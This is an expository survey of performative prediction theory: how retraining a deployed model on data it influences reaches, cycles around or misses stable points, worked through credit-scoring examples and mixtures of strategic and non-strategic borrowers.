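# Stable points of repeated retraining, and whether they survive a mix of strategic and non-strategic people

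## How a deployed model changes the data it is retrained on

Performative prediction is the branch of machine learning theory that studies models whose use changes the data they predict. A forecast of light traffic on a road draws drivers onto that road. When a recommendation system expects people to like a video and puts it at the top of the screen, the placement itself brings the video more views. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the concern to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority would alter the economy it described. The machine learning version dates from 2020 and also considers that the model's owner usually responds to the altered data by fitting the model again.

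Credit scoring is the standard example. A bank fits a model to past loans and uses it to estimate a new applicant's risk of default. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways the estimate changes the data. Applicants with high predicted risk may have to pay a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Applicants may also change the financial habits that the model uses, so that the old correlation between those habits and repayment no longer holds.

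American credit scoring is a well-documented case of the latter. An "authorized user" may use someone else's credit card account without owing anything on it. Federal rules require lenders to consider such accounts when the two people are married. But Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010) explain that lenders generally don't tell the credit bureaus which authorized users are spouses, so the people who build scoring models cannot tell a spouse from a stranger. "Credit repair" companies exploited this. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) reports that they charged $1,000 to $2,000 to add a customer to a stranger's old, well-kept account. This put the good history in the customer's file without changing the customer's own repayment habits. The paper cites one estimate that a single such account lifts 28% of "subprime" borrowers into a better credit segment.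 In 2007 FICO, a leading developer of credit scores, announced that its next model would ignore authorized-user accounts. After warnings that this might break the federal rules, it reduced their weight instead.

FICO's engineers understood what was happening and redesigned the model. A lender can retrain a model without that understanding, by fitting it again to whatever data has come in. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi, 2026), based on fieldwork in Nairobi in 2025, describes both customers adapting to lenders' decisions and lenders routinely updating their models. A data scientist at a large bank said that customers had worked out that using their accounts more raised their loan limits. A practitioner at a large bank also reported updating the models of existing customers' behavior once a month, for every category of loan.

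### The basic definitions

A model is a rule that predicts an outcome y (default or repayment) from a person's features x (income, number of credit lines). θ denotes the numbers that define the rule, such as the weights in a score or a single cut-off, and "model θ" means the rule with those numbers. For a single case z = (x, y), the loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how wrong model θ's prediction is. Squared loss is the square of the difference between prediction and outcome. The 0–1 loss is 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one, so its average is the share of cases classified wrongly.

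The base distribution D0 is the distribution the data would have if nobody reacted to any model. The distribution map D(θ) gives the distribution of the data after the lender deploys model θ. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D(θ) = D0 for every θ. The map depends only on the currently deployed model, not on earlier ones. This is a simplifying assumption, since borrowers do remember earlier models, and some extensions of the theory drop it.

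Since data now depend on the deployed model, it helps to separate the model that produces the data from the model under evaluation. The decoupled risk does this:

R(θ, φ) = the average of ℓ(z; φ) over cases z drawn from D(θ).

It is the loss of model φ on the data that model θ produces. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), the founding paper of the field, lists the deployed model first, as here. Some later papers, including *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), reverse the order, so comparing formulas across papers requires checking which model comes first.

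Three definitions follow. Retraining, which the literature also calls repeated risk minimization, takes the data that the current model θ(t) produces and deploys the model that does best on them:

θ(t+1) = the φ that minimizes R(θ(t), φ).

A stable point is a model that this procedure returns unchanged:

θ_S = the φ that minimizes R(θ_S, φ).

The performative optimum is the model with the lowest loss when each model faces the data it would itself produce:

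θ_O = the θ that minimizes R(θ, θ).

At a stable point, no other model has a lower loss than the deployed one on the data its deployment produces. Finding the optimum instead requires comparing each model on the data that it would produce if deployed. A lender can therefore check for stability using only the data it already has, by fitting a model to current data and seeing whether it beats the one in use. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken stable points to echo chambers because the data there contain no evidence against the deployed model, although another model might have a lower loss once deployed.

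### Strategic and non-strategic people

So far, we have placed no restrictions on the map D(θ). Strategic classification, an older line of research that performative prediction includes as a special case, derives this map from how people respond to the classifier. A strategic agent is a person who changes their features in response to the deployed classifier to get a better decision. The usual method draws a person (x, y) from the base distribution, replaces x with the features that best balance a favorable decision against the cost of changing, and leaves y unchanged. The customer who paid to join a stranger's account fits this description. A non-strategic agent is a person whose features stay the same whatever classifier the lender deploys, perhaps because they have never heard of the score or don't bother to respond to it.

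Real populations presumably contain both. Let p be the share of non-strategic agents and 1 − p the share of strategic ones, and let D_S(θ) be the distribution of the strategic agents' data after they have responded to model θ. The data that reach the lender are then a mixture:

D(θ) = p D0 + (1 − p) D_S(θ).

Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) study this population in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*. Writing D0 in the first term assumes that the non-strategic agents are a random sample of the whole population. If the people who never react are, for example, older or poorer than the rest, the first term is still a fixed distribution but no longer the base distribution. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, use a more general mixture, in which the part that ignores the model may drift over time for reasons unrelated to the model. The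 fixed mixture above is the special case without drift.

Averages over a mixture are weighted averages over its parts, so the decoupled risk splits in the same way. If R0(φ) is the loss of model φ on the base distribution and R_S(θ, φ) its loss on the strategic agents' data, then

R(θ, φ) = p R0(φ) + (1 − p) R_S(θ, φ).

Each retrained model is therefore a compromise. The first term favors the model that best fits the non-strategic people, which is the same in every round. The second term favors the model that best fits the strategic people after they have responded to the latest deployment, and this may be a different model in the next round.

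### A coin whose bias depends on the forecast

The simplest worked example, from Perdomo and colleagues, has no strategic agents in it. The feedback runs through the outcome, as with interest rates that make default more likely. Let the feature x be +1 or −1, which we may read as two groups of borrowers, and let y = 1 mean default. Model θ predicts a default chance of 1/2 + θx. The true chance, once the lender has deployed θ, is

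1/2 + mx + bθx.

Here m is the signal, the part of the difference between the groups that has nothing to do with the model. The feedback slope b gives the extra difference per unit of θ. (For the chances to stay between 0 and 1, m must lie between 0 and 1/2 and b must be below 1/2 − m.)

Under squared loss the best prediction is the true average, so the lender who retrains on the data from θ(t) gets

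θ(t+1) = m + bθ(t).

Setting both sides equal to the same θ gives the stable point, m/(1 − b). If m = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the stable point is 0.222 to three decimal places. Without feedback, the best model would be θ = 0.2, which gives the riskier group a 70% chance of default. Once the lender deploys that model, the true chance rises to 72%, and retraining moves θ to 0.22. The next two rounds give 0.222 and 0.2222, and later changes are too small to matter.

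For the optimum, work out the loss of each model on its own data. A little algebra gives

R(θ, θ) = 1/4 − 2mθ + (1 − 2b)θ²,

and the minimum is at m/(1 − 2b), which is 0.25 for these numbers. The optimum is larger than the stable point because a model that exaggerates the difference between the groups also widens it, and a more lopsided coin is easier to call. At θ = 0.25 the model predicts a 75% chance of default for the riskier group, while the true chance is 72.5%. The optimal model is thus slightly wrong about its own data, and a lender who retrained from it would drift back towards 0.222. Very little hangs on this in the example: the loss is 0.2020 for the model that ignores feedback, 0.2006 for the stable point and 0.2000 for the optimum. The gap can be much larger elsewhere, and whether a stable point is worth reaching is a separate matter.

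### Four things retraining can do

The coin only allows small values of b, but the same recursion appears whenever the outcome is a number with average m + bθ and the lender predicts it with θ under squared loss. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) derives it for whole prediction functions, where the average outcome for each x is a fixed signal plus b times the prediction for that x. The slope b can then have any size and either sign. It is positive when predictions are self-fulfilling, as with default risk and interest rates, and negative when they are self-defeating, as when a school gives extra help to students with a low predicted chance of graduating.

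Subtract the stable point θ_S = m/(1 − b) from both sides of the recursion, and what remains is

θ(t+1) − θ_S = b (θ(t) − θ_S).

Every round multiplies the distance to the stable point by b. The table shows the effect for m = 1, starting from the model θ = 0.

| Feedback slope b | Stable point | Successive models | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, … | steady approach |
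| −0.5 | 0.667 | 0, 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625, … | damped alternation |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, … | lasting alternation |
| 2 | −1 | 0, 1, 3, 7, 15, … | divergence |

Retraining reaches the stable point from every start exactly when −1 < b < 1. A similar condition on the strength of the feedback applies far beyond this example, under assumptions about the loss. When b < −1, retraining also diverges, with the models alternating between the two sides of the stable point and moving farther from it each round. When b = 1, a stable point exists only if m = 0. Otherwise θ = m + θ has no solution, and each round adds m to θ.

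The last two rows of the table show that a stable point can exist even when retraining doesn't lead to it. In both rows, a lender who happened to deploy the stable model would never have to change it, but a lender who started with any other model would not reach it by retraining.

Even weak feedback can keep retraining away from a stable point. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which θ must lie between −1 and 1, the outcome is εθ for some positive ε, and the loss is proportional to the product of outcome and prediction. The stable point is 0. If the lender deploys any positive θ, however small, the outcome is positive, and the model with the lowest loss is −1. Deploying −1 makes the outcome negative, so the best model is then 1, and retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is. This happens because the loss is linear in the prediction, so the best model is at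 one end of the range whenever the outcome is not zero.

Retraining can also either converge or fail to converge in a less artificial setting. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender using a public credit data set of 18,357 people. Simulated applicants could alter three of ten features, including the number of open credit lines, and each applicant shifted these in proportion to the model's weights. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the shifts were small but failed to converge when they were large. In a version with only two features, large shifts made the models visibly swing back and forth. The data set describes real people, but the experimenters chose the formula for their reactions, so the simulation shows what retraining would do if people behaved that way.

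### A case with no stable point

Every case so far except b = 1 has a stable point, even if retraining can fail to reach it. The next example, in Farina and Perdomo's version, has no stable point. The model is a single number θ between 0 and 1, trained with squared loss. The outcome is 1 if θ is at most 1/2, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the lender deploys θ = 0. Every outcome is then 1, so retraining gives θ = 1. That makes every outcome 0, and retraining gives θ = 0 again. No model is best on the data it produces, because any θ up to 1/2 produces outcomes of 1, for which the best model is 1, and any θ above 1/2 produces outcomes of 0, for which the best model is 0. The lowest loss a deployed model can achieve is 1/4, at θ = 1/2. Retraining instead alternates between the two models with the highest possible loss, since each predicts the opposite of what happens.

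The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 also appeared in the table for b = −1, so someone who saw only the deployed models could not tell the two cases apart. With b = −1, the lender could stop the alternation by deploying 1/2, because the outcome would then average 1/2. In the new example, deploying 1/2 produces outcomes of 1, and the alternation starts again.

The two cases differ in whether the outcome jumps as the prediction changes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present a graphical argument from the 1950s, due to Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and independently to Herbert Simon. The graph shows the outcome against the prediction in a square with sides from 0 to 1, so a prediction that comes true is a point on the diagonal. Any continuous curve from the left side of the square to the right side must touch the diagonal, so if the outcome responds continuously to the prediction, some prediction comes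 true. A curve with a jump can cross the diagonal without touching it, as the curve in the example does at 1/2.

Such jumps are a concern in classification because a classifier with a cut-off treats people just above and just below it differently, which gives strategic agents a reason to gather on the favorable side. Non-strategic agents' data do not change in response to the model. If everyone is non-strategic (p = 1), D(θ) is always D0, and the first retraining reaches a stable point. This raises the question of whether a mixed population, with p strictly between 0 and 1, is easier to handle than a fully strategic one, and in particular when it has stable points and when retraining reaches them.

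## The view that retraining settles when people respond weakly

Models are retrained when the data shift and they go out of date. Perdomo and colleagues treated repeated retraining as a process that can reach an equilibrium on its own. If people respond weakly enough to the model, a condition their theorem makes precise, each refit brings it closer to a stable point. A lender who keeps refitting will therefore approach that point without knowing how borrowers respond, or even that they respond at all.

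### The conditions and the result

One condition concerns people's responses. The earth mover's distance W between two distributions treats each as a pile of sand and measures the least average distance one must carry the sand to turn one pile into the other. If every applicant's savings rise by 2 units, the data have moved by 2. If only half the applicants' savings rise by that much, the data have moved by 1. The distribution map is ε-sensitive if

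W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε |θ − θ′| for all models θ and θ′,

where |θ − θ′| is the straight-line distance between the two models' numbers. Non-strategic people don't move, so a larger share of them means a smaller ε.

The other two conditions concern the loss. Its gradient ∇ℓ(z; θ) lists the slopes of the loss in each of the model's numbers, and at the best model for a given data set the average gradient is zero (unless that model lies at the edge of the allowed range). The loss is β-jointly smooth if the gradient changes by at most β per unit of change in the case z, and by at most β per unit of change in θ. It is γ-strongly convex, for some γ > 0, if it curves upward everywhere at least as much as a parabola with second derivative γ:

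ℓ(z; θ′) ≥ ℓ(z; θ) + ∇ℓ(z; θ)·(θ′ − θ) + (γ/2)|θ′ − θ|².

It follows that at distance r from the best model, the average gradient has size at least γr.

Now let ρ = εβ/γ. Perdomo and colleagues prove that if ρ < 1, there is exactly one stable point θ_S, and retraining from any starting model θ(0) satisfies

|θ(t) − θ_S| ≤ ρ^t |θ(0) − θ_S|.

For the squared loss (y − θ)², the second derivative is 2, and moving y by one unit changes the gradient by 2. So β = γ = 2, and ρ = ε. In the linear example, where the average outcome is m + bθ, the data move by |b| per unit of θ, so ε = |b| and the condition ρ < 1 becomes −1 < b < 1.

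### The proof

When θ is deployed, retraining produces a model G(θ). The main task is to show that if two models θ and θ′ are a distance d apart, then G(θ) and G(θ′) are at most ρd apart. The proof below is close to the short one in *The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) and assumes that the model's parameters can take any value. Perdomo and colleagues also cover models whose parameters are confined to a range.

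1. **The data move by at most εd.** This is the definition of ε-sensitivity.
2. **The average gradient moves by at most εβd.** Fix any candidate model φ. Moving one case by one unit changes the gradient at φ by at most β. Turning D(θ′) into D(θ) takes an average movement of at most εd, so the average gradient at φ changes by at most β times that.
3. **The best model moves by at most εβd/γ.** At G(θ′), the average gradient on the data from θ′ is zero. By step 2, the average gradient at that same model on the data from θ has size at most εβd. But if G(θ′) is at distance r from G(θ), strong convexity makes that gradient at least γr. Hence γr ≤ εβd, which gives r ≤ ρd.
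4. **Repetition leads to a single point.** This is Banach's fixed-point theorem. If the first refit moves the model by a distance s, the next ones move it by at most ρs, ρ²s and so on. These distances add up to at most s/(1 − ρ), so the models approach a limit, and retraining returns that limit unchanged. Two different stable points at distance d would have to be at most ρd apart, which is impossible when ρ < 1.

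Applying step 3 to θ(t) and θ_S gives the error bound. The proof uses only the part of the smoothness condition about changes in the data, and later statements of the theorem often omit the other part.

If ρ = 0.5, seven rounds are enough to bring the distance to the stable point below 1% of what it was. If ρ = 0.9, the bound guarantees this only after 44 rounds, and if ρ = 0.99, only after 459. For a bank that retrains every month, 44 rounds take a little under four years and 459 take 38 years. Long before then, borrowers will have changed for reasons unrelated to the model, so the theorem is most useful when ρ is well below 1.

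### What goes wrong without each condition

Perdomo and colleagues also show that each condition is needed, in the sense that without it there are problems on which retraining never settles.

Two of their examples, both described earlier, concern sensitivity. In the one where the outcome jumps at θ = 1/2, no finite ε bounds the sensitivity, because an arbitrarily small change in the model can move the outcome by 1. If ε is finite but ρ is 1 or more, retraining can still fail to settle, as it does in the linear example with b = ρ.

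For smoothness, they use a loss with a kink:

ℓ = C max(−1, yθ) + (γ/2)(θ − 1)²,

with outcome y = εθ. Take ε = 0.1, γ = 1 and C = 30. If the lender deploys θ = 2, the outcome is 0.2. The large constant C makes it worthwhile to push yθ all the way down to −1, where the kink is, so the best model is −5. Deploying −5 makes the outcome −0.5. Pushing yθ down to −1 now requires θ = 2, and the cycle starts again. For any positive ε, however small, a large enough C produces the same kind of cycle.

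Strong convexity is the condition most likely to surprise people who know ordinary machine learning. In ordinary learning, it speeds up the search for the best model, but a loss that is merely convex leads to an equally good model in the end. When the data react to the model, convexity alone doesn't guarantee that retraining settles. In the earlier example with outcome εθ and linear loss βyθ, retraining never stops alternating.

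If a bowl is tilted slightly, a marble resting in it moves slightly, but the same tilt would send a marble on a flat tray rolling to the edge. Steps 1 and 2 of the proof limit the tilt, but only the curvature in step 3 limits how far the marble rolls.

Adding the term (γ/2)θ² to the linear loss stabilizes retraining when ρ < 1. If the lender has deployed θ, the next model φ minimizes εβθφ + (γ/2)φ², and the minimum is at φ = −ρθ, as long as that lies in the allowed range. For ρ < 1, the models still alternate in sign but shrink toward 0. At ρ = 1, they alternate forever at the same size. Practitioners often add such a term, called regularization, to stop a model from fitting noise. Adding it also changes the loss that the lender minimizes.

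### Existence without convergence

A stable point exists under much weaker conditions than the theorem assumes. Perdomo and colleagues prove that there is one whenever the model's parameters lie in a closed and bounded set, the loss is continuous and convex, and ε is finite. Neither strong convexity nor ρ < 1 is necessary. The linear example with no stable point at b = 1 is consistent with this result, since θ was unbounded. If we confine θ to the range from −10 to 10, θ = 10 becomes stable, because the outcome there is 11 and the closest allowed prediction is 10.

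Weak responses therefore matter for reaching a stable point and for there being only one. Once ρ exceeds 1, finding a stable point is computationally hard in general. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a procedure that finds an approximately stable model even at ρ = 1, and the number of deployments it needs stays bounded as ρ approaches 1. The procedure differs from plain retraining, so a lender would have to adopt it deliberately.

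### The credit-scoring simulation

The credit simulation by Perdomo and colleagues gives an idea of how weak the responses must be for retraining to settle. It used data from the "Give Me Some Credit" competition. The experimenters chose the sample so that 45% of the borrowers had defaulted, and rescaled each feature to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Applicants could change how much of their credit they used, their number of open credit lines, and their number of real estate loans.

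The lender fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a default risk. Each applicant wanted a low weighted sum θ·x but faced a penalty of |x′ − x|²/(2ε) for moving from x to x′. The applicant's best response is x′ = x − εθ on the changeable features. Changing the weights by one unit therefore moves each applicant by at most ε, so ε is the sensitivity in the theorem.

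Retraining settled when responses were weak and not when they were strong. But of the strengths tried, which included 0.01 and 80, only ε = 0.01 satisfied the theorem's condition, ε < γ/β. The curvature γ came from a regularization term of 1,000 divided by the 18,357 borrowers, or about 0.054, and β was at least 2, so ε had to be below about 0.027. The theorem therefore covers only very weak responses in this setting. At ε = 0.027, an applicant who faces a weight of 1 on open credit lines changes their number of open lines by less than 3% of a standard deviation.

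Retraining can converge far beyond that range. Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a lender who takes a single gradient step each round instead of refitting fully. None of the response strengths met the stricter condition that guarantees convergence for this method, but the runs with small ε converged anyway. This is expected because the theorem covers the worst case. When ρ ≥ 1, retraining fails to converge on some problems, but a given lender's problem may not be one of them.

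The applicants' reactions are smooth by design, because applicants gain from every small reduction in their score, whether or not it changes the lender's decision. The paper's experiments also reset applicants to their original features each round, although WhyNot, the software package that contains the simulator, has an option that lets them keep changes from earlier rounds. Every applicant is strategic, so p = 0 throughout.

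The analysis also assumes that the lender sees the whole distribution D(θ). With a finite sample, each refit is slightly off, so retraining can at best reach a neighborhood of the stable point. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does so with high probability if ρ < 1/2 and the samples are large enough, but the required sample size grows exponentially with the number of variables. With ten features and an outcome, halving the size of the neighborhood multiplies the sample requirement by 2¹¹, or 2,048. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) lets retraining run until the influence of the starting model fades, then averages the later models to reduce the sampling error. This method still relies on retraining being a contraction.

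### Measuring sensitivity in predictions

The theorem excludes neural networks, because their loss is not convex in their parameters. It also measures how much a model changes by its parameters, which is odd because borrowers never see them and two neural networks with very different parameters can make identical predictions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) therefore assumes that similar predictions lead to similar data. The loss must be strongly convex in the prediction, as squared loss is for any kind of model, and its slope in the prediction must never exceed some number M.

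In exchange, they need a stricter measure of how far the data move. If two models lead to data distributions with densities p and p′, the χ² divergence between them is the integral of (p′ − p)²/p. They require this divergence to be at most ε times the average squared difference between the two models' predictions. They also require that this average grow by a factor of at most C when it is taken over the base distribution instead of a deployed model's data. If any average of two allowed prediction functions is also allowed, each round of retraining multiplies the error by at most √(Cε)M/γ, so the error shrinks when this factor is below 1.

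The stricter measure is necessary because retraining can cycle forever even when the data satisfy the sensitivity condition in earth mover's distance, however small ε is. In the paper's counterexample, the model predicts ux/ε for a case with feature x, where u is the number to fit. Deploying u sets everyone's x to εu, so a model retrained to u′ predicts u′u. The loss is lowest when the prediction is 3.75, whatever the outcome, so the lender's best u′ is 3.75/u. Starting from 1.5, retraining gives 2.5, then 1.5 again, and so on.

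The drawback of the χ² divergence is that it becomes infinite when one model's data include people where the other's include none. If strategic agents all move exactly to the cut-off, they form a spike there, and any change in the cut-off, however small, moves the spike and makes the divergence infinite. The theorem for neural networks therefore doesn't cover the standard model of strategic behavior.

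Mofakhami and colleagues use a different model of behavior, in which rejected applicants try again with new features. An applicant with predicted risk f is rejected with probability f + δ, and predictions lie between 0 and 1 − δ. For squared loss, the factor per round is (1 − δ)/δ, which is below 1 when δ > 0.5. For neural networks, the factor doubles to 2(1 − δ)/δ because averaging two networks of a given size may not produce a network of that size. This factor is below 1 when δ > 0.67, and retraining then reaches only a neighborhood of the stable classifier, which is smaller for more flexible networks.

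The experiment used a small network with six hidden units on the "Give Me Some Credit" data, with δ at 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. Retraining converged at 0.7 and 0.9, as the theory predicts. The theory makes no prediction for the two lower values. This is good evidence that retraining can settle without convexity in the parameters. However, at δ = 0.9 the lender rejects at least 90% of applicants whatever the model predicts, so the model has little influence on who tries again. Even at 0.67, the lowest δ for which the theory predicts convergence, the lender turns away two thirds of the applicants it considers safest.

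### Training on data from earlier rounds

Plain retraining uses only the latest data. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) asked how much a lender could gain by using older data too. They first prove that the rate ρ^t is the best possible guarantee for plain retraining under the original conditions. The linear example already suggests this, because each round multiplies the error by exactly b. They then study lenders who train on a weighted combination of the data from all earlier rounds. A stable point of plain retraining is also a stable point for these lenders, so using old data doesn't change where retraining settles.

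The linear example shows how old data can help. With m = 1 and b = −1, plain retraining alternates between 0 and 1. If the lender deploys 0 and then 1, and from then on trains on equal parts of the last two rounds' data, the next models are 0.5, 0.25, 0.625, 0.5625 and 0.406, which approach the stable point at 0.5. Mixing helps because data from models on opposite sides of 0.5 pull the next model in opposite directions, so much of the pull cancels.

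In a version of the χ² setting, Khorsandi and colleagues prove that averaging the last two rounds raises the convergence threshold from 1 to 2/√3, or about 1.155. No such general improvement is possible in the original setting. The linear example has no stable point at b = 1, so no use of old data could lead to one.

They also prove limits on the speed. Under the original conditions, there are problems on which no combination of past data shrinks the error faster than (ρ/2)^t, up to a constant. In the χ² setting, the corresponding limit is about 0.42 times the plain factor per round. Nobody has shown that a lender can reach these limits. If a lender could reach the first one, the 44 rounds needed at ρ = 0.9 would fall to about six.

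The paper's credit-scoring simulation used the same try-again applicants as before and measured how much a model's loss changed when people reacted to it. Training on two rounds of data instead of one cut this change by almost half, especially early on. Using more rounds reduced it further, but by less and less, while computing time and storage grew in proportion to the number of rounds.

### Several learners at once

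Lenders share borrowers with other lenders, and hedge funds that forecast the same prices move those prices when they trade. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies several learners who predict one outcome from the same features. Each learner's model pushes the outcome in the direction opposite to its prediction, in proportion to that learner's influence, which might represent a fund's capital. Let L be the sum of these influences. After each round, each learner takes a gradient step, whose size depends on a learning rate η, instead of refitting fully.

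If no feature is redundant, this system has exactly one stable point, however large L is. Under some technical conditions, the learners reach it if their learning rates are small enough. But for any fixed learning rate shared by all learners, Piliouras and Yu prove that a large enough L makes the system chaotic in the sense of Li and Yorke, even with two features. This means there are uncountably many starting points from which any two paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then move apart. Predicting the models many rounds ahead would require impossibly exact knowledge of their current state.

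In their simulation, a single number between 0 and 1 describes the model, and the stable point is 0.7. With L = 14 and η = 0.05, the model moves erratically through all 100 rounds because each update near the stable point multiplies the deviation by 1 − 4.2η(1 + L), which is −2.15 here. The learners therefore overshoot the stable point and land more than twice as far away on the other side. With the same L and η below about 0.032, the factor lies between −1 and 1, so small deviations die out.

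A single learner with an influence of 14 would behave the same way, but competition can make L grow without anyone intending it. Even if each new fund is small and cautious, the market can still pass the point at which everyone's learning rate is too high.

Mahrous and Di Pietro study full refitting with many learners, replacing ρ with a matrix Γ. Its entry Γᵢⱼ is an upper limit on how far learner i's best model moves per unit of change in learner j's model. Retraining converges to a single stable point if the spectral radius of Γ is below 1. The spectral radius is the long-run growth factor per step when a vector is repeatedly multiplied by the matrix. With one learner, Γ is a single number that plays the same role as ρ.

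The matrix matters because it records who influences whom. Suppose 100 learners form a ring in which each affects only the next, with strength c. An earlier condition, which pooled all influences into one number, guaranteed convergence only for c below 0.1, while the matrix condition guarantees it for any c below 1. Mahrous and Di Pietro construct problems with a spectral radius slightly above 1 in which learners who see only their own information keep losing for many rounds, whatever update rule they use.

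### Doubts about the conditions

The main objection to this view is that people's responses may not be smooth. Farina and Perdomo, one of whom helped prove the original theorem, now call its restrictions on a model's influence "patently false in practice". Their main reason is that people often use thresholds to act on predictions. A doctor who treats every patient with a predicted risk above 20% will treat someone at 20.1% but not someone at 19.9%, so a tiny change in the model can abruptly change a patient's outcome.

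That is true of the single patient, but whether the whole distribution jumps depends on how many patients are near the threshold. If predicted risks are well spread out, a tiny change in the model moves only a few patients across it, and the earth mover's distance stays small. The data jump when many people share the same score, as in the example where the model gave everybody one number. Even without a jump, ε can be large, and then the theorem gives no guarantee.

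The blog post *Formalizing questions about feedback loops from model predictions* (2021) describes a different way for small changes to have large effects. If an update changes the predictions too much, the person who uses them may stop trusting the model and make all the decisions alone. Mofakhami and colleagues concede that their own measure does not fully capture this, because people often react to the decisions that follow from predictions. They leave sensitivity to decisions for future work.

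In classification, a lender who wants to make as few wrong decisions as possible would minimize the 0–1 loss. This loss is flat almost everywhere and jumps where a decision flips, so it is neither smooth nor convex, and no β or γ exists for it. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a lender who chooses a cut-off by minimizing the 0–1 loss directly, however weakly people respond. Perdomo and colleagues trained on the logistic loss instead and checked that it tracked accuracy in their simulation.

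## The view that non-strategic people steady retraining

The contraction theorem applies only if the population's overall response to the model is weak enough, and people who never respond lower it. If enough of a lender's customers ignore the score, retraining may therefore settle, even if the strategic customers alone would keep the model swinging forever.

### How mixing weakens the feedback

Let ε now be the sensitivity of the strategic agents' data D_S(θ) alone, and let ρ = εβ/γ be the feedback strength that goes with it. Suppose the lender replaces model θ with θ′. In the sand-pile picture, a share p of the sand belongs to non-strategic people and already lies where it should. Only the other 1 − p has to move, so

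W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ (1 − p) W(D_S(θ), D_S(θ′)) ≤ (1 − p)ε |θ − θ′|.

The mixed population thus has sensitivity (1 − p)ε, and the rest of the proof goes through as before. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most (1 − p)ρ. Retraining converges to a single stable point if

(1 − p)ρ < 1, which for ρ > 1 means p > 1 − 1/ρ.

If ρ = 2, more than half the population must be non-strategic, and if ρ = 10, more than 90% must be. When ρ is already below 1, adding non-strategic people still speeds up convergence. At ρ = 0.99, the bound on the distance takes 459 rounds to fall below 1% of the starting distance, but only 40 if 10% of people are non-strategic.

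Lee and Zrnic state this condition for a non-reacting part that may also drift. Li, Yau and Wai (2022) had already proved a more general version in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction with Greedy Deployment and Consensus Seeking Agents*. They consider regional servers that jointly train one model, such as a spam filter, where each server's users respond with their own sensitivity. If the average sensitivity is below γ/β, there is a single stable point and full retraining converges to it. Once the average reaches γ/β, retraining diverges on some problems. People who respond only a little therefore also help to steady retraining. For example, two equally large groups with feedback strengths of 1.6 and 0.2 have an average of 0.9, so a shared model settles even if a model for the first group alone would not.

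The required share of non-strategic people can be unrealistically high. In the credit simulation by Perdomo and colleagues, β/γ was at least 37, so for applicants with ε = 1 the condition holds only if more than 97% of the population is non-strategic. The condition gives only a worst-case guarantee.

Mixing also doesn't remove the need for curvature. With the linear loss from earlier, retraining alternates between −1 and 1. If a share p of people are non-strategic and their outcome is always 0, the average outcome is (1 − p)εθ. This still has the same sign as θ, so the models alternate even if 99% of people never respond. Mixing doesn't help when ε is infinite either. Jagadeesan and colleagues find that when strategic agents move exactly to a cut-off, retraining oscillates for every p strictly between 0 and 1.

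Sometimes, though, the curvature comes from the non-strategic people's loss. Lee and Zrnic point out that only the average loss has to be strongly convex, not the loss on every case. If the strategic agents' average loss is merely convex, while the non-strategic people's has curvature γ, the mixture has curvature of at least pγ, and the factor per round becomes (1 − p)εβ/(pγ). This is below 1 when p > ρ/(1 + ρ), which at ρ = 1 means a non-strategic majority.

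### Where the stable point lies

The condition does not say where retraining settles. For that, it helps to adapt an example from Perdomo and colleagues. Suppose a lender predicts how much its customers will use their accounts next month, with one number θ for everybody and squared loss. Strategic customers adjust their use to the prediction, and their average is m + bθ. Non-strategic customers average m whatever the lender predicts. The overall average is p·m + (1 − p)(m + bθ), so retraining gives

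θ(t+1) = m + (1 − p)bθ(t),

and the stable point is m/(1 − (1 − p)b). The non-strategic share simply shrinks the feedback slope from b to (1 − p)b. The table shows the result for m = 1 and two values of b.

| Non-strategic share p | Stable point, b = −1.5 | Retraining, b = −1.5 | Stable point, b = 1.5 | Retraining, b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | growing swings | −2 | diverges |
| 0.2 | 0.455 | growing swings | −5 | diverges |
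| 1/3 | 0.5 | lasting alternation | none | adds 1 each round |
| 0.5 | 0.571 | converges | 4 | converges |
| 0.8 | 0.769 | converges | 1.429 | converges |

With b = −1.5 and only strategic customers, retraining from θ = 0 gives 1, −0.5, 1.75, −1.625 and so on, with growing swings around 0.4. If half the customers are non-strategic, retraining gives 1, 0.25, 0.8125, 0.391 and so on, approaching 0.571.

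Non-strategic people steady retraining, but the resulting prediction is inaccurate for both groups. At θ = 0.571, strategic customers average 0.143 and non-strategic ones 1, so the prediction is off by 0.429 for each group. At the old stable point of 0.4, the prediction equaled the average of the whole population, but retraining could not reach it. A lender who learned to tell the groups apart might fit a separate model to each. The strategic customers' model would then swing as it did before, because it would no longer be trained on the non-strategic customers' data.

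With b = 1.5, mixing in non-strategic people can remove the stable point that a fully strategic population has. That point is at −2, although retraining would not lead there. As p rises toward 1/3, the stable point moves toward minus infinity. At exactly 1/3, the slope (1 − p)b is 1, and no stable point exists. Just above 1/3, the stable point is very large and positive, and it falls to 10 at p = 0.4 and to 4 at p = 0.5.

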